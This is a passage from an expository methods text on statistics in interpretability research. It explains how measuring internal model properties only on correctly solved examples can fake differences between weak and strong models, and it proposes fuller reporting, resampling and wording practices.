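Neuroscientists faced a similar problem when they compared brain activity in people of unequal ability. If a patient does badly on a task and shows little activity in some brain region, the region may be damaged, or the patient may not be doing the task. Price and Friston (1999), in *Scanning patients with tasks they can perform*, argue that low activity is interpretable only when the patient responds normally. In that case, the low activity shows that the region wasn't necessary for the task.

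This is a good argument for looking at a weak model's successes. If the model gives the right number of legs and a reliable method finds no trace of "spider" in its hidden states, that intermediate result wasn't necessary for the answer, at least in that model. But the rule also limits what researchers can study. *Design and analysis of fMRI studies with neurologically impaired patients* (Price, Crinion and Friston, 2006) describes the choice of task as limited to what the patient can do correctly, so researchers can't study the impaired ability while it is failing.

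Other studies match the groups on performance. In a 2002 study covered in Science News' *Verbal Brains*, Schlaggar and colleagues scanned 19 children aged 7 to 10 and a similar number of adults while they gave one-word responses to single words. They wanted to separate the effects of brain maturation from those of weaker performance, and concluded that some of the differences between the groups reflected maturation. *Developmental changes in human cerebral functional organization for word generation*, by Brown, Lugar and colleagues, also found brain regions where children and adults differed despite performing equally well.

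*Contrasting neurofunctional correlates of face- and visuospatial-processing in children and adolescents* compared young people with and without Williams syndrome, a genetic condition. Those with the syndrome were less accurate on all four tasks, with the largest difference on a Tetris-like one (62.1 against 86.7 percent). When the researchers repeated the analysis on participants matched for accuracy, the map of group differences correlated with the original at 0.77 to 0.90, depending on the task. This is reassuring, although some of the agreement is automatic because the matched participants were also in the full sample.

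Matching participants by performance tends to select the best performers from the weaker group and the worst from the stronger one, so the matched sample may represent neither group. The nearest equivalent for language models is to compare the weak model with an early checkpoint of the strong one that has the same accuracy. This has a similar weakness, because the result describes a partly trained model rather than the one of interest. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that the two models solve the same problems.

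Researchers can also match performance by changing the task. *Motor co-activation in siblings of patients with juvenile myoclonic epilepsy* used a memory test in which participants recall an item from one or two steps back. Because the siblings did worse than the controls, the study compared siblings' brain activity on the one-step version with controls' activity on the two-step version. Median success was 77 percent for the siblings and 88 percent for the controls, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the two groups were doing different versions of the test, and a small study can easily miss a real difference of 11 points.

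The same approach would give a badly wrong result in the three-stratum example. The strong model solves 80 percent of the hard problems, and the weak model would solve 80 percent of a set with four easy problems for every medium one. Their accuracies would match, but Y would average 4 for the strong model and 1.2 for the weak one, even though the two models have the same Y on every problem.

Matching on accuracy is also open to objection because accuracy is itself an outcome of whatever makes the two groups or models different. Frangakis and Rubin point out that the standard ways of adjusting for such later outcomes don't estimate causal effects. If larger models are more accurate because they form the intermediate result more often, matching them with smaller models on accuracy would remove much of the difference the researcher set out to measure.

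## How should such a measure be reported when models differ in ability?

Which average to report depends on the question. The average over solved examples describes how a model works when it succeeds. To show how models differ on the task, researchers should report the average over all examples, because the solved-only average covers a different set of problems for each model. To find out whether two models solve the same problems in the same way, researchers should compare them on the problems both solve.

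In the earlier shortcut example, model A used the mechanism on 50 percent of all questions and in 67 percent of its successes. Model B used it on 20 percent of all questions and in 100 percent of its successes. Someone who wants to know whether the mechanism produced a given right answer needs the share among successes, and by that measure B is more dependable. Someone who wants to know which model runs the mechanism more often needs the share over all questions, which is higher for A. All four figures are correct, but it is a mistake to use the share among successes to compare how often the models run the mechanism.

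Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, faced a similar choice when measuring a model's answers rather than its hidden states. Han trained the model to write short Korean prose instead of long lists, then counted stereotyped answers to questions that don't contain enough information to answer. The rate of stereotyped answers over all questions is the share of questions answered multiplied by the share of those answers that are stereotyped. Most of the change in this rate came from the share of questions answered. Han doesn't treat the small change in the share of answers that are stereotyped as evidence about the model's underlying preferences, because training also changed which questions the model answered.

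### The case for leaving failures out

Failures include refusals, answers in a format the scorer can't read, misread instructions and wrong calculations, so averaging the measure over all of them may not describe any single process.

Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 questions. In both, the top guess settles on average at layer 20 for correct answers, layer 28 for wrong answers and layer 10 for refusals. The first model answers 20 questions wrongly and refuses 20, so its average over all 100 questions is 19.6. The second answers 40 wrongly and never refuses, so its average is 23.2. The 3.6-layer gap arises only because the second model doesn't refuse. The solved-only averages correctly show that the two models behave alike when they succeed.

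The first model's selection gap is only 0.4 layers because the early refusals and late mistakes nearly cancel. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the failures resemble the successes.

A single failure can also be hard to interpret. In Pan and Pan's experiment, on 38 to 51 percent of failed tasks, a model still gave the right answer to the edited version.

These are good reasons to report the solved-only value, but not to report it alone. A researcher can give both values and sort the failures by kind, with a count and an average for each. In the example above, a reader would then see that refusals explain much of the difference. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends sorting failures systematically and checking any automated sorting against human labels on a representative sample. The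 guidance is for tests of what models can do, but the advice works equally well for hidden states.

The researcher should sort the examples using only the model's output, and finish before looking at the internal-state statistic. Otherwise it would be easy to move awkward examples into a category that the analysis leaves out. Dropping refusals from both averages adds another filter, and the share of examples it removes may also differ between models.

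### A minimum report

No published standard seems to cover this case in full, so the table below is a proposal based on the checks and corrections described earlier. It applies them to the three-stratum example, where the statistic is the number of intermediate results that can be read with a lens. The breakdown of failures is invented and was not part of the earlier example. Brackets give approximate 95 percent intervals.

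| Item | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and scoring rule | final answer exactly right, one attempt | same |
| Examples kept | 265 of 300 | 135 of 300 |
| Coverage | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Coverage on easy, medium and hard problems | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.40, 0.05 |
| Failures: wrong, refused, unreadable | 31, 1, 3 | 148, 6, 11 |
| Solved-only value | 2.25 (2.10 to 2.39) | 1.41 (1.29 to 1.52) |
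| All-example value | 2.33 (2.19 to 2.47) | 2.33 (2.19 to 2.47) |
| Selection gap | −0.09 (−0.14 to −0.03) | −0.93 (−1.07 to −0.78) |
| Value on the common set of 135 problems | 1.41 (1.29 to 1.52) | 1.41 (1.29 to 1.52) |
| Right answers expected from guessing | close to none (open-ended answers) | close to none |

The scoring rule should include the number of attempts, the sampling settings and the service that ran the model. Pan and Pan found that models offered under the same name on two services behaved quite differently, which could change the solved set even if the questions stayed the same.

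If the all-example value is missing, the report should state whether nobody measured the failed examples or the statistic is undefined on them. If nobody measured them, someone could run the model again, and until then a worst-case range is more informative than a blank.

The guessing row matters most for multiple-choice tests. In the earlier four-option version of these problems, about 41 of the weak model's 176 right answers (23 percent) would be guesses, compared with about 9 of the strong model's 274 (3 percent).

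#### How to resample

To get the intervals, a researcher draws 300 problems at random from the full 300, allowing repeats, then applies the filter again and recomputes every row. Repeating this many times shows how much each value depends on which problems are in the benchmark. Drawing from the full set, rather than only from those that passed the filter, lets coverage vary too. Each draw should keep all the models' results for a problem together, because a problem that is unusual for one model may be unusual for the others.

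Ordinary significance tests often don't suit two solved sets, because the sets usually overlap only partly. Han's software chooses a test by comparing the lists of examples behind two averages. It allows a paired test if the lists are identical and a test for independent samples if they share no examples. If the lists partly overlap, it allows neither and uses methods such as resampling that account for the overlap.

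Related questions should also be resampled together. Han's 8,139 ambiguous questions came from 264 templates, and questions from the same template share wording. Treating them as independent could make the results look more precise than they are, so Han resampled whole templates.

In the three-stratum example, the two models' solved-only values differ by 0.84, with an interval of about 0.69 to 0.98. Their all-example values are equal in every draw, because the models have the same value on every problem. The interval can therefore be narrow even when filtering to solved examples creates the entire difference. Leaving out the interval doesn't solve this problem either. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

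### What published guidance asks for

Pan and Pan give the most direct advice, although it concerns written reasoning. They recommend using all examples where possible and stating which examples a score covers. When the measure isn't available for every example, they recommend stating the correctness condition and the measurement's limits, and reporting both the solved-only and all-example values if a researcher can estimate both.

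The closest published rule for model internals is in *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, part of an online framework for judging interpretability claims. It recommends reporting a "coverage ratio", the share of evaluated cases in which a claim holds, and acknowledging the rest. Its example is a study that described the "main role" of one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, based on its effect on 76.9 percent of a selected set of prompts. The recommended wording includes that percentage and describes the remaining cases as uncharacterised.

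This ratio differs from coverage, which here means the share of examples left after filtering, and a careful report includes both. If a claim holds on 90 percent of a model's solved examples, and the model solved 45 percent of the benchmark, the researcher has shown it for about 40 percent of the benchmark. Reporting only the 90 percent figure would make the support look much broader.

General standards for reporting evaluations include several of the same items. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for company reports on tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its summary checklist includes the number of test items, the scoring method, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, but has no item on examples left out of a score. This omission matters less for plain accuracy, where wrong answers normally stay in the denominator,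 than for a statistic computed only on right answers.

Two position papers on interpretability support fuller disclosure, though neither specifically addresses the practice of measuring only solved examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) found no sections dedicated to identification assumptions in a hand-picked sample of ten papers or in a less detailed check of thirty more. A study that uses solved examples to describe a whole benchmark should disclose its assumption that the statistic has the same average on solved and failed examples, at least among equally hard problems.

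*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends publishing thresholds, datasets and code in a structured form so that an auditor can recompute the statistics. For a filtered measure, the most useful file would have one row for each model and example, giving the statistic, whether the answer was right, the difficulty stratum and the kind of failure. Other researchers could then try a different scoring rule or difficulty measure, which isn't possible with the totals Pan and Pan published.

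#### Examples of good practice

Some recent papers already do part of this well. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presents each question in eight ways and measures accuracy on questions where the model's choice never changes. It reports this accuracy with the share of questions that qualify, because a model can score higher when fewer questions qualify.

Han does the same for the share of responses in a formal register, which fell from 93.9 percent before training to 50.9 percent after. The scorer could classify 627 of 637 responses before training but only 448 after. Han prints these counts below the table, so readers can check whether the missing responses could explain the drop. Even if every unclassified response after training were formal, the share would be only about 65 percent, while the lowest possible share before training is 92 percent.

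Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools that read activations help an AI agent predict how edits to a prompt will change a model's behaviour, and found no improvement. Their main results use only cases that passed three quality filters. An appendix repeats the analysis without them, and the conclusion is the same. The filters removed confounded or unstable cases, not wrong answers, but reporting results both with and without filtering would work equally well for a correctness filter.

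Their definition of a correct prediction also excludes some edits. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it moves the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moves the rate by at most 15. Edits in between count as neither. Readers need to know about gaps like this as well as the named filters.

### Wording that the numbers support

From the solved-only values in the three-stratum example, someone might write:

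> The stronger model computes 60 percent more intermediate results than the weaker one.

The sentence doesn't mention the filter, and "computes" claims more than a lens can show, since a lens only shows what is readable. A better version would be:

> The stronger model solved 265 of the 300 problems and the weaker one solved 135. On the problems each model solved, the lens read an average of 2.25 intermediate results in the stronger model and 1.41 in the weaker one. Over all 300 problems, it read an average of 2.33 in each.

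The repaired version is longer, but it no longer suggests a nonexistent difference between the models. If an abstract has room for only one comparison, it should give the one based on all examples.

Other results need their own limits:

| Available result | Supported wording |
|---|---|
| Solved-only value for one model | "When this model succeeds, …" |
| All-example values for both models | "Across this benchmark, the models differ by …" |
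| Common-set values | "On the 135 problems that both models solve, …" |
| Reweighted solved-only values | "If solved and failed problems of equal difficulty have the same average, …" |
| No solved hard problems in one model | "On easy and medium problems, …" |

Researchers should give the size of the common set every time they report a result on it, because "on problems that both models solve" could mean 135 problems out of 300 or 2 out of 223.

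### Testing a claim that a statistic grows with scale

Papers often compare several sizes of a model and conclude that an internal property grows with scale. A correctness filter can produce that trend by itself. Suppose we add a middle-sized model to the three-stratum example. It solves 93 easy, 70 medium and 35 hard problems, and its statistic is the same as the other two models' on every problem.

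| | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Solved-only value | 1.41 | 1.88 | 2.25 |
| All-example value | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

On a graph, the solved-only values would appear to grow steadily. Adding more model sizes would make this pattern more convincing, even though it would be no more accurate.

Before claiming that the measure rises with scale, a researcher should check whether its value over all examples also rises. If that value isn't available, the researcher can recompute the strong model's average on each smaller model's solved set. Here this gives 1.41 and 1.88, which match the smaller models' actual values, so filtering to solved examples explains the whole trend. If scale had a real effect, the recomputed and actual values would differ.

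Larger models usually have more layers, so an answer that becomes readable three quarters of the way through the network has a higher layer number in a larger model. Reporting depth as a fraction of the network avoids this, although the number of layers might matter more for some computations. The researcher should choose the unit before seeing the trend.

Lee, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. To apply this to a trend across model sizes, researchers could fit the trend on the smaller models, fix the filter and question set, publish a prediction for the next size, and then measure it. The trend is much weaker evidence if they fit it after looking at every model and could choose among several layers and filters.

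Even a successful prediction within one model family doesn't establish a general law. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* recommends testing a mechanism in at least one other family or limiting the claim to the family tested. For example, Masoomi and colleagues measured the effective dimension of the path through hidden states in three sizes of Qwen2.5. The average over 86 easy and hard mathematics problems, not corrected for answer length, rose with model size. These results support a claim about those three models, but they don't yet support the general claim that effective dimension grows with scale.
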